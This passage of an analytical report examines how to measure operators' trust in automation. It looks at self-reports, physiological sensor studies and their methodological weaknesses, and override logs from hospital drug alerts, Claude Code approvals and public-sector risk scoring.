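The weak result for decision time is consistent with two reviews of trust in automation. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that had measured both stated trust and dependence, their term for acting on a system's advice or using the automation. The average correlation across people was "quite low", so those who said they trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, say the relationship is generally positive but its strength varies widely. They cite work in which it grew stronger with more complex combat systems and in unfamiliar situations.

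A low correlation across people doesn't rule out a close relationship within each person. Suppose three clerks rate their trust in the camera at 3, 5 and 7 in dry weather and override 8%, 12% and 8% of its readings. In the rain, each rating falls by a point and each override rate rises by 10 percentage points. Trust and overrides are uncorrelated across the clerks in either weather, yet every clerk overrides more when her own trust falls. A system that learned each clerk's usual pattern could use that relationship. The low average correlation is therefore a stronger objection to judging a new operator's trust by her override rate than to tracking one operator's trust over time.

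Patton and Wickens also looked at experiments that deliberately varied the automation's reliability, which bear more directly on tracking trust. Higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. An estimator that treated a change in dependence as an equal change in trust would therefore register only about half of the real change. A closed-loop system that relied on it could be slow to detect that trust had climbed too high, and after a correction it might keep intervening because the operator's behaviour had not yet changed as much as her trust.

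Ranes and colleagues found an even weaker link between reported trust and behaviour among professionals. Seventeen active-duty military aviators worked on four simulated flight tasks at once, each with automation available that was either 70% or 90% reliable. Neither their general tendency to trust technology nor their answers to the Jian checklist predicted how they used the automation. With only 17 people, a simple correlation across participants would have to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. The study's models used repeated trials, so that figure is only a guide, but Ranes and colleagues could easily have missed a modest relationship.

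Patton objects that using dependence as a measure of trust treats the two as if their correlation were 1. The weak relationship in these studies makes it harder to infer trust from overrides alone. This matters less when the main goal is to predict whether the operator will catch the system's next mistake.

### What else changes an operator's behaviour

Workload is the best-documented alternative explanation. The aviators were more likely to switch automation on when prompted if they rated their workload as high. Kohn and colleagues cite similar evidence that busy people may rely on automation because they have no attention to spare, and that people with too little to do may check it routinely.

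An estimator could try to correct for workload by also measuring it. In the docking experiment, participants had to press a button when a light changed colour, but only when the steering left them free. The longer the light stayed on, the busier they presumably were. That measure alone predicted an unseen participant's reported workload to within one level on a 10-point scale 56% of the time. Adding task and background data raised the figure to 75%. These predictions are useful but rough, and any error in them would carry over into the trust estimate.

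An operator who trusts automation less than a colleague does can still rely on it more if he has less confidence in his own work. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe a model by Gao and Lee in which an operator's preference for automation is her trust in it minus her confidence in doing the job by hand. Suppose an experienced clerk puts the camera's accuracy at 90% and her own at 97%, while a new clerk puts the camera's at 75% and his own at 60%. The differences are −7 and +15 points, so the new clerk relies on the camera more although he trusts it less, and a system that judged trust by reliance would rank the two in the wrong order.

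Patton tested this idea in three experiments in which people could choose whether to use automation. In the first, a simulated warehouse job, people used the automation more the further their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence. Making the job harder didn't affect use, but it didn't change their self-confidence either. In the second, participants looked for hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and their use of the automation differed between the easiest and the hardest. In the third, which used the same task, perceived difficulty also influenced use. How hard an operator finds the job may therefore matter as much as any outside measure of its difficulty.

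Similarly, people rely more on themselves when the stakes are high, according to Kohn and colleagues. The clerk might retype every code on containers of hazardous chemicals but accept the same camera's readings on containers of shoes, even though she thinks the camera is equally accurate on both. Most laboratory experiments can only put small sums of money or simulated lives at stake, so the reliance they record may not match the same people's reliance at work.

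Habit is harder to separate from trust because both build up with experience. Kohn and colleagues report Lee and Moray's proposal that operators lean toward manual control but dislike switching between manual and automatic. On that account, an operator takes over only when distrust outweighs the reluctance to switch, and may then stay in manual control after trust has recovered. Repeated alarms can also tire people. In *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, a survey of 239 nurses at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania, alert fatigue was the factor most strongly associated with an intention to override. The nurses reported their intentions at a single point in time, and nobody observed their overrides.

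Kohn and colleagues recommend pairing behavioural measures with self-report to see how much of a change in behaviour reflects trust, though they note that few researchers do so. The advice suits experiments better than working systems, where self-report would bring back the interruptions that embedded measures are meant to avoid. Asking occasional questions might be a tolerable compromise if they were limited to moments when behaviour and workload changed together and the cause was unclear.

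### Good and poor predictions

An experiment at Ohio State University shows what can happen when people follow a system whether it is right or wrong. *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes the experiment, which tested AI support for monitoring patients remotely. The participants were 450 nursing students, most of them undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed vital signs and laboratory results for 10 patient cases and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Depending on the condition, they saw no AI output, the predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, notes pointing out relevant data, or both the prediction and the notes.

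Participants performed well if they showed high concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and low concern for those who were not. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%, but performance fell by more than 100% when the algorithm was most wrong. Such a fall is possible if, for example, performance is scored as concern for emergency patients minus concern for the others. If that score were 4 points without AI, a 110% fall would make it −0.4, meaning participants were slightly more concerned about the patients who were not heading for an emergency.

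Researchers can calculate how far a person moves toward the advice in this experiment, but they can't count overrides, because participants gave graded answers rather than accepting or rejecting the advice. If a student would rate a patient 3 alone, the prediction corresponds to a 9, and she answers 7, she has moved four of the six points, or 67%. An operator who relies on predictions appropriately would move far toward good ones and very little toward bad ones. The fall in performance suggests that many participants moved toward both.

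The result also shows why an evaluation needs enough cases where the AI is wrong. The AI would have looked like a clear success if it had been tested only on accurate predictions, and an average over a realistic mix of cases could have hidden the collapse. The sample is large for this field, but 12 nurses are too few to show how experienced staff would respond, even though the analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience.

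The notes had very little influence, even when the data they pointed to did not support the prediction. The researchers had expected them to matter more, but found that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, outweighed everything else on the screen. Participants may have followed the bar because they trusted the algorithm or because it was the easiest thing to see.

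## Laboratory experiments on brain, skin, heart and eye signals

Operators who seldom touch the controls leave few actions to analyse, but their brains, skin, hearts and eyes produce signals continuously. Several laboratories have tried to estimate trust from these signals. They usually record the signals while people supervise a simulated system, ask them about every half minute how much they trust it, and train a model to predict the answers.

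### What each sensor records

No sensor records trust directly. Each one records a bodily process that might change with trust but also changes for other reasons.

| Signal | What the sensor records | Why it might vary with trust | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Voltages at the scalp produced by brain activity | A wary operator may pay closer attention or react differently to errors | Workload, drowsiness, blinks, eye movements, muscle tension |
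| Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) | Oxygen in the blood of the outer brain, measured with light through the scalp | Checking a doubtful system takes mental effort, which increases local blood flow | Any other mental effort, heartbeat, breathing |
| Electrodermal activity | How well the skin conducts electricity, which depends on sweat | Doubt or surprise may be arousing | Heat, movement, stress, excitement |
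| Heart rate and its variability | Beats per minute, and variation in the time between beats | Relying on a doubtful system may be stressful | Workload, breathing, posture, exercise, fatigue |
| Pupil size | Diameter of the pupil | Pupils widen with mental effort | Light, arousal, other mental work |
| Gaze | Where the eyes point and for how long | A doubtful operator may check the system more | Screen layout, competing tasks, boredom |

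Gaze has the clearest connection with trust, because operators usually check a system by looking at it. In *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026) contrast two earlier experiments on automated vehicles. In one, people spent longer watching a parking system that they reported trusting less. In the other, with a self-driving golf cart, heart measures agreed little with what people did or said. Stites and colleagues suggest that heart rate and its variability may reflect stress or workload more than trust.

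Even the direction of an effect can differ between tasks. Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures*, found that higher skin conductance went with higher trust, although they cite a driving study that found the opposite. Their participants played Tetris while the car drove itself, and the researchers suggest that those who trusted the car may have enjoyed the game more, in which case their skin conductance partly reflected excitement about the game.

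### From recordings to an estimate

*Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (2025) describes an experiment at the University of Colorado Boulder that used all the signals in the table, plus breathing. Twelve people looked for troop movements in simulated satellite data. An automated system produced two new classifications of the data every 30 seconds. Participants could leave a classification alone, or open it, examine three pieces of evidence, and agree or disagree. As a second task, they chose places on a map for the satellites to photograph.

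Each participant worked with a different version of the system on each of four days. Two versions were right 84% of the time and the other two 67%. At each level of accuracy, one version gave explanations in terse, robotic language and the other in natural language. The researchers did not tell participants how accurate the systems were.

The researchers turned the recordings into trust estimates in six steps:

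1. **Recording.** Software put the signals, the task events and the trust ratings on a common clock. Participants also stared at a crosshair before each trial so that the researchers could measure their resting levels.
2. **Cleaning.** Filters removed slow drift and interference from the mains supply. The researchers also removed parts of the EEG that came from blinks and other eye movements.
3. **Features.** They divided each six-minute trial into eight 45-second periods and summarised each period in numbers, such as average pupil size or the strength of a brain rhythm. With 16 measures from button clicks and the answers to background questionnaires, they had 680 features. They adjusted the bodily features for each person's resting or average level.
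4. **Labels.** The task paused every 45 seconds, and participants used a slider from 0 to 1 to rate how much they trusted the system. Twelve people, four sessions, six trials and eight periods gave 2,304 ratings.
5. **Model.** A statistical method called LASSO discarded features that added little to the predictions. The researchers then fitted an ordinary linear regression, in which each remaining feature is multiplied by a weight and the results are added up. The models kept about 320 features on average.
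6. **Testing.** Before selecting features, they set aside one random trial from each person's six in every session. They compared the model's predictions for those trials with the slider ratings, and repeated the whole process with ten different random splits.

They scored the predictions with Q², which compares the model's errors with those from always guessing the average rating:

Q² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors ÷ sum of squared differences from the average rating)

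A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than guessing the average scores 0. The Colorado models averaged 0.64 on trials not used to fit them, so their squared errors were 36% of those from guessing the average. They averaged 0.83 on the data used to fit them. Such a drop is normal, and the lower score better indicates how a model would perform in use.

The typical error on new trials was 0.13 on the slider's 0-to-1 scale, compared with about 0.22 for guessing the average. Errors of this size are still too large for the tolerance band in the port example, where they would cause needless interventions nearly half the time.

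The result also can't be credited to bodily signals alone, because the model that the researchers fitted to all the data included how often participants reviewed classifications, how often they agreed with the system, and their answers to the background questionnaires. The researchers propose removing sensors one at a time to see which are necessary. Until someone does that, it is unclear how much the sensors add to a log of button clicks.

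### Comparing accuracy with guessing

Some studies sort trust into two categories and report the percentage of cases that the model classifies correctly. Unlike Q², this percentage doesn't include a comparison with guessing, so it can be high just because one category is much more common.

Ayoub and colleagues had usable data from 59 students in a driving simulator. The car drove itself but could ask the student to take over, for example because of a deer or a cyclist ahead. One group received eight correct requests. In the second, four of the eight requests were false alarms, and in the third, the car failed to make four of the eight requests. Students rated their trust from 0 to 10 every 25 seconds. False alarms did not significantly lower trust, so the researchers excluded that group from the model, leaving 37 drivers.

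One study used 17 features of skin conductance, heart activity and gaze from the 25 seconds before each trust rating to predict whether the rating would be at least 5. Its best model, which combined many small decision trees, was right 81.6% of the time. But 1,745 of the 2,229 ratings were 5 or higher, so always predicting a rating of at least 5 would have been right 78.3% of the time.

| | Model by Ayoub and colleagues | Always answering "trust" |
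|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.6% | 78.3% |
| F1 score | 89.1% | 87.8% |
| Low-trust ratings detected | About 31% | 0% |

The F1 score, which the researchers treated as their main result, combines the percentage of "trust" predictions that were right with the percentage of actual trust ratings that the model found. It does not count correct detections of low trust. The bottom row of the table, derived from the published results, shows that the model missed about two-thirds of the low-trust ratings. When the researchers used equal numbers of high and low ratings, accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. The signals therefore carried information about trust, but much less than the F1 score implies.

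Akash, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines*, recorded EEG and skin conductance from 48 people and kept the data from 45. Participants imagined driving a car with a sensor that detected obstacles. On each trial, the sensor reported an obstacle or a clear road, and participants chose whether to trust the report and then saw whether their choice was right. The sensor was always correct in reliable trials and correct half the time in faulty trials.

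The researchers labelled data from reliable trials "trust" and data from faulty trials "distrust" instead of asking participants for trust ratings. They chose these labels because hundreds of online participants had tended to trust the sensor in reliable trials and distrust it in faulty ones. They then divided the time between each report and the response into overlapping one-second windows, about 129 per person, and calculated 149 features for each window. Using the same 12 features for everyone gave an average accuracy of 71.22%. Choosing features for each person, usually four or five, gave an average of 78.55%, with individual results ranging from 62% to 100%.

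The published error rates suggest that roughly 55% to 60% of the windows came from faulty trials, so both approaches beat guessing. But three features of the design probably inflated the scores:

- **Overlapping windows.** Each window shared half a second of signal with the next, and the researchers divided windows at random between training and testing. A test window with a neighbour on each side had about a 96% chance that at least one of them was in the training data.
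- **Time.** Each person completed the reliable trials in one block and the faulty trials in another. A classifier could tell the blocks apart by anything that changed slowly, such as tiredness or the contact between electrode and skin. Half the participants had the blocks in reverse order, but that doesn't solve the problem when each person has a separate classifier.
- **Choice of features.** The second approach chose each person's features by how well they worked on the same data that the researchers later used to report accuracy. This could account for some of its seven-point advantage.

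### New trials and new people

A trust estimator that works on new trials from people in its training data may still fail on new people. Testing it on new trials from the same people shows whether it could later work for an operator it already has data on, while testing it on new people shows whether it could give a useful estimate of a new employee's trust as soon as they put on the sensors.

The Colorado score of 0.64 is for new trials. *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* reports that predictions got worse when the researchers left out all of a person's data, but gives no figure. The researchers attribute the worse predictions to large differences between individuals.

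Those differences can also inflate a model's score on new trials. Suppose one operator's ratings average 0.2, another's average 0.8, and each operator's ratings vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.1. A model that identified the two operators and always predicted their averages would have a Q² of 0.90 without detecting any change in trust. Some of the Colorado participants did report steadily high or low trust. The model fitted to all the data also used age, race and questionnaire scores, which don't change during a session and could nearly identify each person in a group of 12.

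Sessions raise a similar problem, because a model could simply identify the day from the signals. The training data included five of the six trials from each day, and the participant used the same version of the system, with the same sensor fitting, in all six. Adjusting for resting levels reduces this risk but may not eliminate it.

Ayoub and colleagues describe ordinary cross-validation, which splits ratings rather than drivers into training and test sets, so the same drivers would have appeared in both. Because each driver also experienced only one kind of car, a model could have used a driver's usual heart rate to infer whether that driver's car missed hazards.

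The shared model in the 2018 study was also less general than its name suggests, because Akash and colleagues used the same features for everyone but trained a separate classifier for each person. They chose the features without using data from 12 of the participants, and accuracy for those 12 was 73.13%. This is good evidence that the features work for new people, but each new person would still have to provide training data.

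The docking experiment's model used no bodily sensors and scored 0.48 on unseen participants, on the same scale as Q². The tasks were too different to rank this model against the Colorado model, but the comparison shows why researchers who use sensors should report results on unseen participants, which is the harder test.

Ayoub and colleagues suggest a practical compromise in which a model trained on many people is adjusted to each new driver. That might work well for a clerk who will use the same camera system for years. It would help less with an operator who covers a single shift, or after an update that changes the task. Each of these models was trained and tested on one task, and the conflicting results for skin conductance are a reason to expect them to perform worse when the task changes.

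### Following trust as it changes

The Colorado model performed worst for participants whose ratings swung sharply, the people for whom a running estimate would be most useful.

In *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference*, Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues (2026) worked on this problem with the same satellite task and a different group of ten people at the University of California, Davis. Trials lasted about 11 minutes, and participants rated their trust every 30 seconds. In one trial the ratings rose and fell across three-quarters of the scale, while in another they stayed within a range of 0.15.

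The only sensor was a 62-channel EEG. The researchers measured the strength of six brain rhythms at each channel, which gave 372 features, and compared three models. The static model predicted each rating using only the EEG at that time. The linear dynamic model was a state-space model, so its estimate also depended on the previous state. The nonlinear dynamic model first used a small neural network to compress the 372 features into two numbers, then tracked those numbers over time and converted them into a trust estimate.

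| Model | Average correlation with ratings | Average error (0-to-1 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear dynamic | 0.600 | 0.123 |
| Linear dynamic | 0.489 | 0.128 |
| Static | 0.364 | 0.170 |

To test whether these differences were statistically reliable, Qin and colleagues averaged each person's results and compared the ten averages. They had divided each person's trials into training and test sets 20 times, which produced 200 results for each model. Because those results came from only ten people and reused the same recordings, treating all 200 as independent would have exaggerated the evidence.

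After this correction, the nonlinear model's correlation was still significantly higher than that of the linear dynamic model (p = 0.0021) and the static model (p < 0.0001). Its error was still significantly lower than the static model's (p = 0.0020), but not the linear dynamic model's (p = 0.297). The nonlinear model therefore followed the rises and falls in trust better than the linear dynamic model, but its estimates were not reliably closer to the ratings.

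Correlation measures whether an estimate rises and falls with the operator's trust ratings, but a closed loop also requires the estimate's absolute level to be accurate. An estimate that was always 0.2 too high would still correlate perfectly with the ratings.

The correlation of 0.60 is in one way a stricter result than the Colorado Q², because Qin and colleagues calculated it separately for each person, so steady differences between people could not raise it. It still explains only about 36% of the variation in a person's ratings. Each person's test trials also came from four different days and systems, so some of the correlation may come from differences between those days.

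The nonlinear model also smoothed its estimates using EEG from later in the trial, which a live system wouldn't have. It could run on past data alone, but the published scores are for the smoothed version. For the linear dynamic model, the paper describes only a type of filter that uses past data. If the researchers tested it that way, some of the nonlinear model's advantage may come from the smoothing.

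### Do the signals measure trust?

An estimator can predict trust ratings by detecting something other than trust that changes at the same time. In the Davis experiment, the most consistently informative features were slow brain rhythms at the front of the head. Qin and colleagues link the brain rhythms their model used to attention, mental workload and the regulation of emotion, all of which could change when an operator starts to doubt a system. But blinks and eye movements also produce slow voltages at the front of the scalp, so Akash and colleagues discarded two frontal channels. Qin and colleagues cleaned their recordings instead, which may have left some of these voltages in the data. If eye movements explain part of the result, a camera might be able to replace the EEG cap.

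Stites and colleagues looked more directly for a brain response related to trust. They used a flanker task, in which people respond to the middle letter in a row, such as the H in SSHSS, and ignore the letters around it. The 24 participants, all employees of Sandia National Laboratories, did the task themselves and also watched a simulated algorithm do it. They saw a white letter followed by the algorithm's answer in yellow, so its mistakes were obvious. The algorithm was right 60% of the time in some blocks and 90% in others. Participants rated their trust after each block and gave the more accurate algorithm much higher ratings.

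Stites and colleagues averaged the EEG over the one second after each answer and looked for three responses to the algorithm's mistakes. They did not find the earliest, which a 2018 experiment by de Visser and colleagues had found. The second appeared after mistakes, but its size did not depend on the algorithm's accuracy or on participants' trust, whereas in the 2018 experiment it had varied with both. The third, about half a second after the answer, was larger when the 90%-accurate algorithm made a mistake. The researchers compare it to the brain's usual response to a rare event, so it may reflect surprise rather than trust.

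Only one of 12 correlations between these responses and trust ratings was significant. In one of the 60% blocks, people with a smaller third response reported higher trust. The researchers corrected only for the four tests on each response. Correcting for all 12 tests would have made this result non-significant too. They say that no known brain response is specific to trust in automation. With 24 people, they could have missed a modest relationship, and participants had nothing at stake when the algorithm was wrong. Still, the failure to repeat two of the 2018 findings is a reason to doubt that either response could serve as a general trust signal.

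Another limitation of this kind of signal in a working system would be that researchers have to average the brain's response over many clearly timed events, and the 90% blocks contained only 16 mistakes. The operator also has to notice the mistake. A clerk who trusts the camera so much that she doesn't look at its readings would have no response to a wrong one, and neither would a clerk who was daydreaming.

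Signals can also change when reported trust doesn't. In *Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles Under Distinct Driving Styles*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 13 people ride in a simulated car that drove normally, aggressively or hesitantly. Trust ratings fell significantly after the aggressive drive but not after the hesitant one (p = 0.77). Yet EEG power at the front of the head fell in both drives, and the number of long looks rose from 115 in the normal drive to 201 in the hesitant one. Li and colleagues suggest the long looks may reflect reduced trust in the car's decisions.

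A simpler explanation is that the hesitant car took longer to cover the same route, with creeping and prolonged stops that would leave more time for long looks. The average look actually shortened, from 600 to 549 milliseconds. Everyone also had the normal drive first, so some of the EEG change might come from time spent in the simulator. The questionnaire could have missed a small loss of trust, but the signals aren't enough to show that it did. Li and colleagues call their results preliminary.

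Searching through many signals also risks finding relationships that arise by chance. Crowell, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Potential Indicators of Team Trust*, compared about 300 variables from soldiers in a combat vehicle simulator with three trust questionnaires. At the usual 5% threshold, 300 variables unrelated to trust would produce about 15 false positives per questionnaire. Heart rate, heart rate variability and breathing rate were related to trust in both autonomous systems and human teammates, so they might reflect trust in general or how demanding a mission was. Crowell and colleagues present the work as exploratory and call for studies that deliberately change trust.

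A stronger experiment would change trust and workload separately. At the port, researchers could lower the camera's accuracy while keeping the queue constant, then lengthen the queue while keeping accuracy constant. A good trust estimate would fall when accuracy dropped and stay about the same when the queue grew. The Colorado researchers acknowledge that the measures from their map task can't be separated from workload.

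A confounded estimator may still be useful if conditions never change, but it becomes risky when they do. Suppose a model has learned to classify high arousal as distrust. On a busy night, the queue makes the clerk tense, and the system misclassifies her tension as under-trust. It then sends her a message about how reliable the camera is, just as rain is making the camera less reliable.

### Training on self-reports

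Most of these models reproduce any bias in the self-reports they are supposed to replace, and a high score on new trials only shows that they do so consistently. Qin and colleagues say that slider ratings are not an objective record of trust. The Colorado researchers checked their slider against the Jian checklist and found that the two shared 72% of their variance. This is good evidence that a quick slider can replace a longer questionnaire during training, but both are self-reports and could share the same bias.

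The model needs ratings only during training, so the operator can work without interruptions afterwards. That would be an advantage even if the estimates were no better than her own answers. But training takes a lot of work if each operator needs her own model. Colorado participants each gave 192 ratings over four days, and those at Davis gave more than 300. Training also differs from normal work, because the task in the Colorado experiment paused for every rating. If frequent prompts make people look harder for errors, their signals in training may differ from their signals at work.

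Researchers can also check whether different kinds of measure agree. If ratings, overrides and gaze all change together when a system gets worse, a bias in the ratings is less likely to explain the result. Qin and colleagues recommend adding records of reliance and intervention for this reason. However, the measures may not agree, as the golf cart experiment shows, and workload could make several of them change together. The evidence that they reflect trust is therefore strongest when they agree while workload stays constant.

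Akash and colleagues avoided the bias of self-report by labelling data according to whether the sensor was reliable. These labels are a poor choice for calibration because they assume that people trust a reliable system and distrust a faulty one, so every period of over-trust is counted as distrust. A model trained perfectly on them would estimate low trust whenever the system was faulty, even when the operator trusted it completely. The calibration loop would then have no gap between trust and reliability to correct.

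Researchers could instead train a model to predict whether an operator will catch the system's next mistake. They can check that prediction without asking the operator anything, at least in a simulator where they know every right answer. The model would estimate future performance rather than trust, but that estimate may be more useful for some safety purposes.

### Wearing the sensors at work

Bodily measures can be uncomfortable, although researchers often call them unobtrusive because the operator doesn't have to stop and answer questions. In the Colorado experiment, two trained staff fitted each participant with a sensor cap, eye-tracking glasses, a chest band, heart electrodes and electrodes on two fingers. The researchers say it would be unrealistic to wear all of this in real operations.

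Some of the laboratory precautions would also be hard to keep up at work. Akash and colleagues cleaned participants' skin with alcohol, applied conductive cream, kept the room at 72–74°F and asked people to hold their hands steady on the desk. The clerk at the port uses her hands to type, and her booth may be cold in the morning and hot by noon. Ayoub and colleagues attached electrodes to the left foot and a pulse sensor to the ear, which leaves the hands free but would suit a seated driver better than someone who walks around.

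Data loss was common even under supervision. Ayoub and colleagues excluded 15 of their 74 participants because the sensors or the simulator malfunctioned. Stites and colleagues lost an average of 21.5% of trials to EEG noise, and 76.7% for one participant. A working system would need a rule for handling missing data. If it treated missing data as normal trust, a loose electrode could stop it from correcting an operator who trusted the machine too much or too little.

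The Colorado researchers expect that one or two sensors might eventually do nearly as well as six, but they have not yet tested this. Gaze is a strong candidate because a camera near the screen can record it without the operator having to wear a sensor. But employees may object to a camera that follows their eyes all day, and the law may limit what an employer can record.

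## Override records from systems in use

Many workplaces already keep records that can be used to measure trust from behaviour, without cameras or electrodes. Hospital software logs each warning that a doctor dismisses, and coding tools log each command that a programmer approves. These logs cover far more decisions than laboratory experiments do, and the decisions have real consequences. But the logs do not measure trust directly, and they seldom show whether the system was right.

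### Drug-safety alerts in hospitals

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, software checks the order and may show an alert, for example about a dangerous combination with another drug. The doctor can change the order or override the alert.

Most hospitals that publish figures report very high override rates. At the hospital in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts. The paper also finds little change over 20 years in the rates reported elsewhere, which were 88%, 95% and 58% in early studies and 91%, 94% and 96% in recent ones.

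Not every hospital fits this pattern. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* covers 46,212 alerts in Saudi Arabia, where doctors overrode 22% in emergency care, 26% on the wards and 29% in outpatient clinics. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about painkillers that may not suit a patient's genes. Prescribers overrode 40% of them in 2020, 34% in 2022 and 40% in 2024, differences that were not statistically significant. Rates varied much more between specialties, from 4% in emergency medicine to 57% in rheumatology.

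None of these rates separates correct alerts from false alarms, and a logged override doesn't always mean that the doctor ignored the advice. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a 2013 review of 496 overrides in primary care, found that doctors justified 44% of them by saying they would monitor the patient as recommended, and another 17% by saying they would adjust the dose as recommended. Logs can also miss overrides. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports that many doctors who seemed to accept an alert later ordered the same drug again, so the study counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override.

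In *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research*, Schneider, Punjani and colleagues (2026) checked a small sample of 65 logged alerts from a Canadian hospital against patients' charts. They could confirm that 57 had appeared on a clinician's screen. For all 57, the log correctly recorded who saw the alert, when it appeared and whether the clinician overrode it. A hospital log can therefore record clicks reliably even though the reasons for them are unclear.

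### Approvals and interruptions of coding agents

Claude Code is a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it originally asked for approval before each action, but users could switch to automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervised Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026.

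People who had used the agent fewer than 50 times chose full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that had risen to more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) to about 9%. Under the usual rules, more automatic approval indicates more trust, while more interruptions indicate less. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

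Anthropic also interprets the gradual rise in automatic approval as growing trust, but acknowledges that some users may simply be changing a default they dislike. Selection could contribute too, since people who distrusted the tool may have stopped using it long before their 750th session. An interruption is not clearly a sign of distrust either. In a sample of 500,000, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% changed the requirements partway through.

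Anthropic has some data on how often Claude Code succeeded for its own staff. Between August and December 2025, staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, which suggests that the system had improved. However, Anthropic used Claude, the model that does the work in Claude Code, to judge how hard each task was and whether it had succeeded.

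An override rate can depend heavily on which decisions the analyst counts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to run individual commands but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented. Anthropic doesn't give the sample size for either figure.

### Risk scores in public services

Some public bodies use software to score people's risks or needs, and let an official disagree with the score. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own data protection authority, describes several such systems in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Spanish police use one of them, VioGén, to assess the risk of domestic violence, and an external audit found that officers followed the software's recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS doesn't give the number of cases, any trend over time or how often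 the recommendations were right.

Poland's job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. In those offices, a low override rate would have reflected the managers' instructions as much as the advisers' trust.

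### Why an override rate falls

Users of Claude Code appear to be rejecting fewer commands than they used to. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier Anthropic figure of 93% for the approval rate. If Anthropic calculated that figure and its newer one the same way, rejections have fallen from 7% to 3%.

The fall in rejections has at least four possible explanations. Claude Code may have improved and now propose fewer commands worth rejecting. Users may trust it more than they should. They may be tired of the prompts and no longer read them. Or the prompts may have changed, because users can write rules that approve some commands in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. If the rules mostly removed safe commands, the remaining prompts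 should have been riskier and rejections should have gone up. The change in prompts may therefore have hidden part of the fall instead of causing it.

The painkiller alerts show how strongly the mix of cases can affect an override rate. Prescribers overrode 60% of alerts for patients with a previous prescription for this type of painkiller, but about 4% for everyone else. About 60% of the alerts concerned patients with a previous prescription. If that share dropped to 40%, the overall override rate would fall from 37% to 26%, even if the rate within each group stayed the same. The mix also changes in practice, as it did at the hospital in *Construction and refined management of a pre-prescription review system*. Prescription alerts there rose from 115,452 in 2021 to 196,179 in 2024, and the proportions at different warning levels changed too.

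Fatigue can raise or lower an override rate. The easiest response for a tired doctor is to dismiss a drug alert, which counts as an override, while the easiest response for a tired programmer is to approve a permission prompt, which doesn't. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguish two possible mechanisms of alert fatigue. Clinicians may be overloaded by too much work and too many uninformative alerts, or they may stop responding to an alert after seeing it many times.

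The evidence on alert fatigue is suggestive but weak. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them, and reported a greater loss of vigilance, than nurses who received fewer than 10. Part of the data was self-reported and the study was cross-sectional, so it can't show that the alerts caused the difference. Some apparent fatigue may be low trust. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a clinician said staff felt no fatigue from their system's alerts because the alerts were ineffective and nobody relied on them.

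### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose the clerk at the port used to override 10% of the camera's readings and now overrides 4%. The table compares two possible reasons.

| Per 1,000 readings | Before | Now, if the camera has improved | Now, if she over-trusts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera errors | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Errors she corrects | 90 | 36 | 36 |
| Correct readings she changes | 10 | 4 | 4 |
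| Override rate | 10% | 4% | 4% |
| Errors she misses | 10 | 4 | 64 |

The port's log would show the same 40 overrides under either explanation, and 36 of them would be justified either way, so checking the overrides wouldn't show which explanation is true. The port would have to check the 960 readings she accepted, of which either 4 or 64 are wrong.

**Independent second reviews** can find those errors. A colleague who rechecked 100 accepted readings at random would probably find about seven errors if the clerk over-trusts the camera and none if the camera has improved. At 20 seconds per check, this would take about 33 minutes. Second reviews work much less well for rare faults. In the seal inspection described earlier, only five of the 94,910 containers without an alarm had a broken seal, so finding one would take about 19,000 inspections on average.

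Reviews cost more when they require an expert, and the expert may be wrong. In the 2013 study of primary care, reviewers judged 158 of the 496 overrides (about a third) inappropriate. A reviewer who can see the first person's decision may also be inclined to agree with it. The EDPS notes that having two people judge a case separately reduces this bias, although it means paying both for the same work.

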